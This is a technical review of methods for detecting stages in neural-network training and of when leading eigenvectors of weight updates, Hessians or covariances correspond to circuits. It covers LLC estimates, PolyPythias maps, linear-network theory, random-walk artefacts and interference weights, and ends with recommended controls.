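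Their experiments with different training setups are more informative. When they removed batch normalisation and residual connections, which stabilise training, from ResNet18, the map forked right after the initial state. Of the 40 runs, 29 made the change of state associated with fast learning and passed the accuracy threshold after 3,530 steps on average. Twelve made the change associated with slow learning and took 7,260 steps on average. (One run made both changes.) In the opposite experiment, adding layer normalisation and using smaller batches made the modular-addition network learn about 30 times faster and removed the forks. The detours therefore come from the training setup and aren't necessary for learning the task.

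A plot of validation accuracy would show which runs were slow, but the map also shows that their weights took a different course soon after memorisation. It would be difficult to use this to flag slow runs during training, because the rescaling uses the mean and standard deviation of checkpoints that don't exist yet.

### Maps of fifty language models

*PolyPythias* applied the same method to language models. The researchers added 45 runs to the existing Pythia models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, which gave ten runs per size. Each run lasted 143,000 steps. They used five states at every size, a number close to the best by the BIC, and found these average steps for the changes of state:

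| Parameters | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31 million | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160 million | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410 million, without two outlier runs | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

At the four smaller sizes, the standard deviation of the timing across seeds was at most 3,500 steps. At 410 million parameters, it was more than 20,000 steps for the first three changes, even without the outliers.

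The later boundaries look like divisions of a gradual trend. In the smallest model, the last three changes come 33,000, 34,000 and 36,000 steps after the ones before them, and training ends 35,000 steps after the final change. Dividing a straight line into equal parts would give nearly the same spacing.

The known circuits also form too early to explain most of these boundaries. Earlier work cited in *PolyPythias* found that induction heads and several other types of attention head appear in Pythia models between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Only the first change of state is near that range. *PolyPythias* suggests that the early changes may be too consistent across seeds to reveal a connection with circuits, and that establishing one may require intervening in training.

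Two runs, both at 410 million parameters, looked unusual on the maps. They entered the third state early, went back to earlier states, and never reached the fourth. The variance of their singular values rose and then fell sharply, at about the time their performance dropped. They had departed from the usual sequence of states well before their test scores got worse. But they were also the only runs with spikes in the loss, so the loss alone was enough to identify them as outliers.

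The researchers also used the share of time a run spent in each state to predict its final accuracy. At 410 million parameters, these shares explained 99% of the variation between seeds, though much of that variation came from the outliers. At the other sizes they explained between 3% and 75%. With ten runs and four independent shares, a regression explains about 44% on average even when the shares are irrelevant, so most of these results are weak.

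Models fitted to the runs with 31, 70 or 160 million parameters could also sort the largest model's checkpoints into states, and the resulting shares explained over 95% of the variation in its accuracy. That would be useful for monitoring a large run that is too expensive to repeat. However, reliable predictions needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, which is too late to save much by stopping a bad run.

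### Counting the directions that matter

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a single number that measures how complex a network is near one setting of its parameters. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The LLC describes how quickly this volume shrinks as ε decreases. For small ε, V(ε) is approximately proportional to ε^λ, sometimes multiplied by a power of ln(1/ε), where λ is the LLC.

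For one parameter w with loss w², the values of w that keep the loss within ε of its minimum lie between −√ε and √ε. This region has volume 2ε^(1/2), so λ is the exponent, ½. If the loss is w⁴, the volume is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is ¼. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first region by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC. If the loss is a sum of separate terms for each parameter, their contributions add, so d parameters with quadratic losses have an LLC of d/2.

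Multiplying w² by 100 makes the valley steeper but leaves λ at ½. The LLC therefore differs from the usual measures of flatness, which use the loss's curvature. The largest curvatures don't indicate how many directions have no effect, and counting the directions with zero curvature doesn't distinguish w⁴ from a parameter that does nothing.

Computing the volume directly is impossible in millions of dimensions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* introduced an estimator that uses random sampling instead, and tested it on networks with up to 100 million parameters. Starting from a checkpoint w*, the sampler takes a small step that lowers the loss on a random batch of data, adds random noise, and pulls the parameters slightly back toward w*. After many repetitions, it visits settings with a probability density proportional to

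exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where L is the loss, nβ sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss, and γ is the strength of the pull. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

With γ = 0 and a minimum at w*, each direction in which the loss is quadratic raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), whatever its curvature. Multiplying by nβ gives ½, which is the correct contribution to the estimate. A quartic direction raises the average loss by 1/(4nβ), so it contributes ¼. When many directions hardly affect the loss, the sampler can move far without raising it much, so the estimate is low.

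The pull toward the checkpoint, however, makes the estimate depend on curvature. For a direction with loss ½hw², the estimate becomes ½ × h/(h + γ/nβ). In the language-model experiments below, γ is 100 and nβ is 21.7, so γ/nβ is about 4.6. A direction with curvature 4.6 then counts as ¼ instead of ½, and one with curvature 0.1 counts as 0.01. The estimate can therefore rise because the loss gets steeper in directions that the network was already using.

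Researchers can't simply remove the pull. The LLC is defined only at a minimum, and a network mid-training isn't at one. Without the pull, the sampler may move to weights with lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make the estimate negative. A strong enough pull gives stable values throughout training, but nobody has yet explained theoretically what these values measure away from a minimum.

### Why complexity might change in stages

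Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect the Bayesian posterior over parameter settings to change in stages as data arrive. For n examples, the probability of a region around a minimum depends mainly on its free energy, approximately nL + λ ln n, and is higher when the free energy is lower. The first term penalises error and the second penalises complexity.

Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 20. With little data, the first region has the lower free energy because it is simpler. The second does once 0.01n exceeds 10 ln n, at about 9,100 examples. The posterior then moves quickly from the first region to the second, so the loss falls and the complexity rises.

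Ordinary training doesn't compute the posterior, so the theory applies only by analogy, but there are some signs that the analogy is useful. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026) derives exact formulas for the LLC of quadratic networks and reports that changes in the LLC over training track the emergence of generalisation in grokking. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning, where regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) replaces the loss. It predicts that training proceeds in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

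### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer, attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters. They divided its 50,000 steps wherever the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure:

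| Stage | Steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses token positions and learns common phrases |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads attend to the previous token |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
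| 5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

They identified each development with a separate measurement. At the end of the first stage, the model's predictions were closest to the frequencies with which one token follows another in the training data. Setting the position information to zero barely changed the loss before step 900 but increasingly harmed the model afterwards. During the second stage, the model also became much better at predicting common sequences of three or four tokens.

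The induction circuit visibly formed during the third and fourth stages. Two heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the previous token, then two heads in the second layer became induction heads, and in-context learning improved as they did. But the heads had already begun to read from and write to shared directions in the second stage, before any measurable change in attention patterns or outputs. The circuit therefore began to form before the boundary at step 6,500.

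### How the boundaries are chosen and whether they recur

Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve and calculated its slope on a logarithmic time axis. They placed a boundary at each checkpoint where the slope crosses zero, or where it comes closest to zero and is within a chosen tolerance of it. The procedure needs no human judgement once the checkpoint spacing, amount of smoothing, time axis and tolerance are fixed, but the result depends on those settings.

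Some boundaries depend on these choices more than others. The LLC stops rising at step 6,500, where the third stage begins, and stops falling at step 8,500, so both are turning points. The LLC grows both before and after the boundaries at step 900 and at step 17,000, where the fourth stage ends, so a stricter tolerance could remove them.

The fall between the two turning points is only 1.57. In a smaller transformer that the same researchers studied, repeating the estimates with different random numbers gave a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. They reused the same batches and noise at every checkpoint, which makes each curve smoother but doesn't remove the error. The best evidence that the fall is real is that the first four stages appeared in all five seeds they trained. The last stage was less consistent, and in three of the seeds it split further.

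The turning points are barely visible in the loss. Each time the number of steps doubled, the loss fell by an average of 0.43 nats in the second stage, 0.47 in the third and 0.40 in the fourth. Only in the last stage did the decrease slow, to 0.22 nats. A test of in-context learning would have shown the induction heads more directly.

The smaller transformer gives a clearer example of a change that barely shows in the loss. It had about 50,000 parameters and learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. Between steps 126,000 and 320,000, its LLC fell by 44 while the loss fell by only 0.05. During this period, many weights in its final normalisation layer moved towards zero, and the model got worse at inputs of unusual size. The runs from all five seeds went through the same five stages. Measures based on curvature missed three of the four boundaries between stages,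 although two of the four were clearly visible in the loss.

In the theory's standard example, complexity rises as the loss falls. Hoogland and colleagues note that existing theories of how networks develop don't account for the stages in which complexity falls. They don't claim that other models will develop in the same order. They describe the link between the LLC and structure as suggestive because they haven't shown that one causes the other.

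Computing the curve for the language model took about 200 hours on one data-centre graphics processor. For the extra seeds, the researchers used fewer sampling chains, which cut the time to about two hours per run on Google's specialised chips. Each estimate takes as much compute as a few hundred to about 10,000 training steps, and this should grow roughly in proportion to the compute per step. An estimate takes much less compute than the full curvature matrix, but far more than the hidden Markov model's statistics.

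### One coefficient for each attention head

An LLC for the whole network can show that something changed but not where. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the LLC for individual attention heads in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. The sampler changes the weights of one head and keeps the rest of the network fixed. Computing the loss on a particular kind of data also shows how much the head matters for that data.

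As the heads took on different roles during training, their curves separated. Wang and colleagues also used the curves to find a previously unidentified circuit that handles multigrams, or recurring combinations of tokens. This brings the method closer to identifying circuits than any of the whole-network statistics. Researchers must still choose the components beforehand, so a circuit that uses parts of several heads may be hard to recognise.

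### A toy model with twenty seeds

An informal replication from 2026 tested whether the LLC tracks the formation of structure in a much simpler network. The network is trained to compress a list of inputs, mostly zeros, into two numbers and then reconstruct the list. In some runs, the effective rank of its weight matrix, a measure of how many independent directions the matrix uses, stays at about 1.81 for a while and then jumps to 2.00.

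The researcher trained the model with 20 random seeds and otherwise identical settings. Only about a quarter of the runs showed this plateau and jump, and about one in five got stuck at a poor solution. In the runs with a clean jump, the LLC was consistently higher at the jump than at randomly chosen moments of the same run. With only about five such runs, this is limited support for the LLC as a marker.

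The LLC tracked the late jump in rank, but the network had begun to represent its inputs much earlier, at around step 700. A researcher who used the LLC to date the formation of these representations would therefore have dated it too late.

The researcher also varied the sparsity, the probability that an input is zero. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network represented only two inputs and had no such transition. Yet its LLC changed about three times as much over training as it did at the standard sparsity of 0.7. The researcher concluded that the total change in the LLC is not a reliable sign of a circuit, and recommended using the LLC only to confirm findings from other measures.

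Part of the difference could come from the sampler. Inputs are non-zero 70% of the time at a sparsity of 0.3 and 30% of the time at 0.7, so the same weights affect the loss more than twice as often at 0.3. This makes the loss steeper, and because the sampler pulls the weights toward the checkpoint, a steeper loss raises the estimate. Repeating the comparison with several strengths of the pull would show how much this matters.

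The result suggests that a large change in the LLC does not always mean a new circuit has formed. It applies less to the five stages of the language model, because Hoogland and colleagues divided training where the curve levels off and ignored the size of the change between those points. Nobody has run the corresponding control for their method, which would be to count the plateaus in networks that learn nothing abruptly. The low share of clean jumps also suggests that five seeds are a small sample, even if all five agree.

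### Three phases in the covariance of activations

Statistics of a network's internal activity also divide pretraining into stages. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), ran checkpoints from the OLMo-2 and Pythia language model families on 15,000 text passages. They took the last layer's vector for each passage's final token and computed the covariance matrix of these vectors.

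They summarised its eigenvalues by an effective rank, which they call RankMe. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i, the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10%, as in the earlier two-parameter example, give 1.38. They also measured how steeply the eigenvalues fall from largest to smallest.

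The effective rank dropped quickly at the start of training, while the learning rate was still increasing. It then grew by a factor of two to three, and later fell again as the variance concentrated in fewer directions. The loss fell almost steadily throughout, so it would not have shown these reversals.

In the Pythia models, predictions matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training data most closely near the end of the expansion. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose mostly during the later contraction. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to the model learning to use longer stretches of text. The order resembles that in Hoogland and colleagues' language model, which learned common phrases before it developed in-context learning, but the two studies used different models and measured different abilities.

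The phases don't necessarily mean that circuits are forming. Li and colleagues reproduced all three in a simple linear classifier with no attention heads or induction circuit. The classifier had more classes than internal dimensions, and some classes were much more common than others in its training data. The initial drop also coincides with the increase in the learning rate, which could change the representations even if the model learned nothing new.

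The boundaries are the reversals in the curves, so they are easier to define than the states of a hidden Markov model. They appear in both model families, at sizes from below one billion to 12 billion parameters, and in intermediate layers as well as the last. This evidence is broader than the evidence for the LLC stages. But OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in training, so the number of phases may depend on how long training continues. All the Pythia models in the study also trained on their data in the same order, so agreement between sizes doesn't establish agreement between seeds. The *PolyPythias* checkpoints could be used to test agreement between seeds directly in models with up to 410 million parameters.

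## When a leading eigenvector is a unit of function and when it is not

Dividing training into stages shows when a network changed, but usually not which weights were responsible. To find the circuit, researchers often look at the leading eigenvector. Theory shows that this eigenvector is a unit of function in one simple kind of network, and the conditions for that result help explain why the same interpretation fails in other networks.

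### A network that learns one direction at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that learns which properties belong to which living things. It multiplies its input by a weight matrix W₁ and the result by a matrix W₂, with no nonlinear step in between. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the network learns differently with two.

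The task amounts to a table of correlations between inputs and outputs. Singular value decomposition splits the table into modes. Each mode links a pattern over the inputs to a pattern over the outputs with a strength s. In a slightly extended version of their example, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each has one property of its own. The strongest mode covers what all four share, and the next one separates animals from plants. Two weaker modes separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. The four modes' strengths are in the ratio 2.6 to 1.7 to 1 to 1.

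Suppose the network has learned a mode up to strength a, with each matrix contributing √a. If the steps are small, a changes at the rate

da/dt = (2/τ) a(s − a),

where τ is a time constant that grows as the learning rate shrinks. Growth is slow at first, because the gradient for each matrix is proportional to the weights in the other, and both are small. It is fastest at a = s/2 and stops at a = s.

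Under this equation, the ratio a/(s − a) is multiplied by e^(2st/τ) after time t. The ratio starts at a₀/(s − a₀), where a₀ is the starting strength, and equals 1 when the mode is half learned. The half-learning time is therefore

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

With a₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 3 is half learned at 1.33τ and a mode of strength 1 at 3.45τ. The table follows both, along with the direction of the current update:

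| Time | Strong mode (s = 3) learned | Weak mode (s = 1) learned | Angle between the update and the strong mode's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00τ | 12% | 0.7% | 3° |
| 1.33τ | 50% | 1.4% | 4° |
| 1.87τ | 96% | 4% | 45° |
| 2.50τ | 99.9% | 13% | 89° |
| 3.45τ | 100% | 50% | 90° |

In this case, the eigenvectors are units of function, meaning parts of the task that the network learns separately. The eigenvectors of the first layer's covariance W₁ᵀW₁ are the modes' input patterns, and its eigenvalues are the learned strengths a. Each eigenvalue rises in its own S-shaped curve, and the matching eigenvector shows which distinction the network has just learned. The hidden units are less informative because their activity is determined only up to an arbitrary rotation, as Saxe and colleagues show. This rotation cancels in W₁ᵀW₁ but not in W₁W₁ᵀ.

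The updates also give an early signal, because their direction turns from the strong mode to the weak one at about 1.87τ, when the weak mode has only 4% of its final strength. But the updates are then about a seventh of their largest size, so noise could hide the turn. A circuit read from the updates at that moment would also be an equal mixture of the two modes.

These stages do not appear in a network with only one weight matrix. Every mode approaches its final strength exponentially at the same rate, so all are half learned at about 0.69τ.

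### What the result depends on

*Neural networks*, a 2023 review, describes the same mode-by-mode learning in deeper linear networks. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) sets out the assumptions behind the exact solution for two layers. The inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the learning rate is small. The starting weights are also small, equally strong in both layers, and arranged so that the modes don't interact.

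Larger starting weights make the learning stages overlap. When the strong mode is 90% learned, the weak mode is 3% learned with a₀ = 0.001 and 42% learned with a₀ = 0.1.

Transformers violate most of these assumptions. Attention multiplies several functions of the input together, and the feed-forward layers are nonlinear. Some tokens are far more common than others, so the inputs don't have equal variance. Adam rescales each parameter separately, which breaks the rotational symmetry that the solution relies on. Each layer also has no fixed correlations to learn, because its inputs and the errors it receives change as the other layers train.

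The linear theory is still relevant. Saxe and colleagues compare it with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network that learned to separate animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. The linear network goes through the same sequence. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* also compares the theory with nonlinear networks, but cautions that the match probably depends on the problem. The theory is therefore a reason to test whether an eigenvector in a transformer is a circuit, but it doesn't establish that it is.

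### Curvature as a guide to function

Variance measures how much the weights moved, which may have little to do with what the network computes. Curvature is more directly related to function. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and at a minimum its leading eigenvector is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases the loss the most.

In the earlier two-parameter network, whose output depends only on a − b, moving along the leading eigenvector of the updates did not change the output. If the loss is (a − b − 1)², its Hessian has rows (2, −2) and (−2, 2). The eigenvalue is 4 for the direction where a increases and b decreases by the same amount, and 0 for the direction where both increase equally. The Hessian's leading eigenvector is therefore the direction that changes the output.

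*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) adapts this idea to networks that haven't reached a minimum. It replaces the training loss with a behavioural loss, the mean squared difference between the outputs of a modified network and those of the original. The original weights are always a minimum of this loss. Apart from a constant factor, the Hessian there is the average of ggᵀ over all training examples and outputs, where g is the gradient of one output with respect to the weights. This Hessian is therefore also an uncentred covariance, but one taken across examples and outputs.

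If an eigenvector has an eigenvalue of zero, a tiny step along it leaves every output on the training data unchanged to first order, but larger steps can still change them. For example, if the loss is (w₁w₂)², the Hessian at the origin is zero. Changing either parameter alone from there has no effect, but changing both raises the loss.

The number of directions that matter also depends on how large a change in loss counts as significant. For the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, the quadratic term dominates when the loss is far below 0.0001, and the quartic term dominates when it is far above. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore measure complexity at a chosen level of loss, and write that how to choose it is still an open problem.

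### Modules from Hessian eigenvectors

One informal project tried to separate circuits using the Hessian. The researchers took two datasets, handwritten digits and random square patterns, each labelled from 0 to 9. They averaged a digit and a pattern with the same label into one image and trained a small classifier on these mixtures. Either the digit or the pattern was enough to identify the label, but the network learned to use both. It correctly classified about 95% of the mixtures and more than half of the images in each separate dataset. For the main experiments, they used a version with extra training on the separate datasets to get a cleaner signal.

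To disable digit recognition, they took a leading Hessian eigenvector of the loss on digits, removed its components along the leading eigenvectors of the loss on patterns, and moved the weights in the remaining direction. The loss on digits rose while the loss on patterns stayed low. The procedure also worked with the two tasks swapped, and they concluded that the network contained two largely independent modules.

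The procedure makes this outcome likely. Moving the weights along a direction of high curvature for digits harms digit recognition, and removing the components of that direction that matter most for patterns protects pattern recognition. The experiment's new finding is that what remained after the removal still harmed digit recognition. But in a network with 100,000 parameters, a random direction has on average only 0.01% of its squared length inside any given ten-dimensional subspace, so the leading eigenvectors for two tasks could be almost perpendicular without forming separate modules. A useful comparison would be to split a single dataset into two random halves and measure how much their leading eigenvectors overlap.

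The researchers also had to know the two abilities in advance and have data for each. They report that they couldn't simply sort the eigenvectors for the mixed data into those for digits and those for patterns. For modular addition, they developed a search that doesn't need this information. It pushes the weights away from the trained solution until a module breaks. Four circular patterns in the first layer were still recognisable after the weights had moved 10 units, and one had broken after 15. They considered this unsupervised method the part of their work least likely to extend to large models.

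### Singular vectors as changes in capability

*Performing an SVD on a time-series matrix of gradient updates*, an early forum proposal, suggests that singular vectors of the gradients might mark changes in capability. The experiment used a digit classifier trained for two epochs, about 2,000 steps, and decomposed the gradients from 400 randomly chosen steps. On average, 92.5 singular values were at least a tenth as large as the largest.

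A set of 400 gradients can have at most 400 non-zero singular values, so 92.5 should be compared with 400, which gives 23%. The original comparison used the roughly 2,000 singular values expected if nothing interesting was happening, which gave 5%.

Even a small share could simply reflect shrinking gradients. A commenter gave the example of 1,000 perpendicular steps, where step n has length 1/n. The steps share no direction, yet only ten singular values are at least a tenth of the largest.

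The author listed other explanations, including that the result is a quirk of linear algebra with little use for understanding networks. In the discussion, the author agreed that random matrices would probably make a better baseline and that including the earliest updates changes the singular vectors. The author planned to test whether the singular vectors mark capabilities, using an agent that had learned to walk to the corner of a maze and then to any cheese nearby. If they do, removing the right one would stop the agent from going to the cheese without affecting its walk to the corner. The post reports no result for this test.

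Another commenter had tried a similar decomposition on Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network and found five large components. Subtracting one of them improved generalisation, so it appeared to hold the memorised solution. The other four each combined a few frequencies but were hard to interpret, even though the network's algorithm was already known.

### Smooth curves from a random walk

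A few components can also dominate a series of checkpoints when the network learns nothing. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein calculate how much variance each principal component explains in a random walk, where every step is independent. If the walk is long and has far more dimensions than steps, component k explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, so the first three components explain about 61%, 15% and 7%.

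This happens because independent steps in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular. The inner product of two positions then depends only on how many steps they share, so every such walk has nearly the same Gram matrix. The result holds for any distribution of steps with zero mean and finite covariance, provided the steps vary in far more directions than there are steps.

The components also look meaningful when plotted over time. The position along component k follows cos(πkt/n), where n is the number of steps. The first component moves smoothly from one extreme to the other, while the second moves to the opposite extreme and returns. Plotting the two against each other gives a parabola, since cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, and its turning point comes halfway through the walk. Other pairs trace Lissajous curves. Someone looking for a phase transition could easily mistake a turning point for one.

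The first component is even larger when positions are measured from the starting weights instead of from the mean position. A random walk then has 8/π², or 81%, of its total squared displacement in one component, so the 70 to 80% in Xu's multi-task networks without weight decay is not by itself evidence that they were learning along one direction.

Some features of real training change the spectrum. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, shifts more variance to the leading components in walks of limited length. A steady drift dominates the first component, while the rest still look like those of a random walk. A pull toward a minimum keeps the walk from wandering indefinitely, but in many dimensions the walk settles at a fixed distance from the minimum and doesn't return to it. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the component variances for a linear model trained on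 CIFAR-10 and a large image network trained on ImageNet resembled those of a random walk with drift.

This problem mainly affects positions, since the steps of a random walk have nearly equal singular values.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, had to decide whether a turning point was real. They trained two-layer transformers to infer a linear rule from up to 15 examples in the input and apply it to a new case. Each network learned from a fixed set of rules, and the size of the set varied between networks. A network could memorise the rules in its set or use ridge regression, a general method that also works on new rules. With sets of intermediate size, the networks approached ridge regression and later moved toward memorisation.

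Carroll and colleagues ran a joint principal component analysis of all the networks' predictions on the same 512 sequences. The first component mostly followed the progress of training. The second corresponded to the difference between the two methods, and networks that changed method had a turning point along it. The two components accounted for 27.5% of the variance.

They knew that a random walk could produce such a turning point, so they compared it with the error on new rules, which they measured separately. For a set of 128 rules, this error reached its minimum at step 14,700, about when the second component turned, and then rose. They say they trust the turning points only because of this agreement. Their results also changed noticeably when they used evenly spaced checkpoints instead of ones spaced more closely early in training. The analysis used outputs, so it gives no direct evidence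 about eigenvectors of the weights, but the same precautions apply to both.

### Circuits that grow together

A covariance matrix can only separate movements that happen at different times or in different proportions. Suppose one circuit uses the weight direction p and another uses q, and every update strengthens both by the same amount. Every update is then a multiple of p + q, so p + q is the only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue. Saving more checkpoints doesn't help, because the two circuits never change separately.

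The four two-parameter updates from the earlier example show a milder form of the problem. If a and b belonged to different circuits, neither diagonal eigenvector would describe a circuit.

If the two variances are exactly equal, any non-zero covariance, however small, gives the same diagonal eigenvectors. With variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.01, the eigenvalues are 1.01 and 0.99, and each eigenvector is still an equal mixture of the two circuits.

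An eigenvector can also mix circuits that grow at separate times, because circuits that share weights may grow in directions that aren't perpendicular, and eigenvectors must be perpendicular. Suppose p and q are unit vectors 60 degrees apart, and the network takes one step along each. The eigenvectors point along p + q and p − q, not along p or q, and their eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5.

In the network of living things, the canary-salmon and oak-rose distinctions are two modes with the same strength in the data. If they also start at the same strength in the network, they grow along identical curves, and the updates contain only their sum. The network could still lose either distinction and keep the other.

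Modular addition is similar, because the five key frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network form over the same long period. The commenter who decomposed that network's training history pointed out that two components can't separate six directions, one memorising and five generalising.

A leading eigenvector that combines components can also be a unit of function. The two heads of an induction circuit depend on each other, so a direction that strengthens both could describe the circuit well. But the covariance would look the same if two unrelated heads happened to form at the same time. Changing the training data to delay one ability could distinguish these cases, because unrelated heads should then form at different times.

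### Nearly equal eigenvalues

When two eigenvalues are equal, every direction in the plane of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector. When they are nearly equal, a small error can turn the eigenvectors a long way within that plane. The Davis-Kahan theorem limits how far. If the true covariance matrix is C and the measured one is C + E, one standard version states that

sin φ ≤ 2‖E‖/δ,

where φ is the angle between the true and measured eigenvectors, ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which the error E stretches any vector, and δ is the distance from the eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue of C.

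For a matrix with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, the gap δ is 1, and an error of size 0.1 can turn the leading eigenvector by at most about 12 degrees. With eigenvalues 1.01 and 0.99, the bound on the sine of the angle is 10, which does not limit the angle because a sine never exceeds 1. An error of 0.1 in the off-diagonal entries would turn this eigenvector by 42 degrees.

Errors this large are realistic when the window is short. If ten updates were independent Gaussian draws with a known mean, the estimated variance along any fixed direction would have a standard error of about 45% of the true variance. In Xu's GPT-2 run, the ratio σ₃/σ₄ was sometimes as low as 1.00, so at those points the third and fourth directions had no separate meaning. A gap that closes before a transition therefore makes the directions on either side harder to identify when they are most interesting.

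The plane spanned by two eigenvectors can be reliable even when the individual eigenvectors aren't. In modular addition, the circle for each frequency has no natural starting point, so its sine and cosine directions often have similar eigenvalues. Another run may then return a rotated pair, which makes the plane the unit of function. Researchers can compare planes by measuring how much of each direction in one lies inside the other, provided a clear gap separates the plane's eigenvalues from the rest.

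### Large weights with no useful function

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by assigning the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This creates connections between unrelated features, because a signal along one direction also has a small component along the others.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied unwanted connections between features in a small model that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. If W is the matrix that compresses the features, WᵀW contains the effective weight from each input feature to each output feature. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself. The other connections are interference weights, which don't help the model and may increase its loss.

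WᵀW is also the layer covariance, up to scale. Because W has only 20 rows, this matrix has at most 20 non-zero eigenvalues, so it can't have a separate leading eigenvector for each of the 100 features. With five features spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, WᵀW has two eigenvalues of 2.5 and three of zero. The two leading eigenvectors are waves across all five features, and neither corresponds to a single feature.

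Olah and colleagues trained the model with two seeds. The useful weights were positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. The runs could be compared this way because the inputs and outputs have fixed labels, unlike hidden units. A weight's size was a good guide to whether it was useful in this model, but not in a more complex one with 128 features in 16 dimensions, where useful and interference weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues call the note very preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

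In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson found the same problem in a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They expanded the model into about 331 million virtual weights, which are the direct connections between interpretable parts such as input tokens, features and output tokens. These connections all pass through a vector of only 256 numbers.

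The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output token raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Other parts of the model usually outweigh it, so its effect on the output probabilities is about a thousandth as large as the effect of the most effective weights from "IN".

Each weight received two scores. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities, and helpfulness is how much the loss rises when the weight is removed. Both helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, though the most effective weights were helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss far more.

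Large weights are sometimes informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights correctly favour pieces of Chinese characters. The model was still complex without its ineffective weights. Almost half of the weights in a random sample had a positive average helpfulness. Counting only weights with a statistically significant benefit would still leave tens of millions to interpret in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of parts would reduce this number.

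They scored individual connections and didn't test eigenvectors. But singular value decomposition ranks directions by size alone, so a harmful weight counts as much as a useful weight of the same size. The matrix of direct connections between tokens also has at most 256 non-zero singular values for 4,096 tokens, so most tokens can't have their own singular vector.

### Controls for reading an eigenvector as a circuit

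Each of these failures can produce a clean spectrum with a prominent leading direction. The following controls help to rule them out:

1. **Compare checkpoints with a random walk.** Flip the sign of each update at random, add the updates up again and repeat the analysis. This keeps the size of every step but removes any steady progress. It doesn't work for the uncentred update covariance, which stays exactly the same when updates change sign. For that matrix, a better comparison is random updates with the same lengths and the same variance for each parameter.

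2. **Compare the eigenvector with other directions.** Random directions in the whole parameter space are too easy to beat. If a network with a million parameters is sensitive to only 100 directions, a random direction has on average 0.01% of its squared length among them. Random mixtures of the recent updates, or lower-ranked eigenvectors from the same window, make a harder test. Each should have the same length as the direction under test, and ideally the same share of it in each layer.

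3. **Change the window and the spacing of the checkpoints.** Two windows of ten updates that share nine will agree almost automatically, so the windows should not overlap. If two eigenvalues are close, the comparison should use the plane they span. A direction may legitimately change as the network moves from one circuit to the next, but a small change in window length shouldn't produce a different circuit.

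4. **Repeat the analysis with other seeds.** Once the units are comparable, the agreement should be stronger than between networks trained on random labels. Disagreement doesn't prove that a direction is meaningless, because the networks may have learned different solutions.

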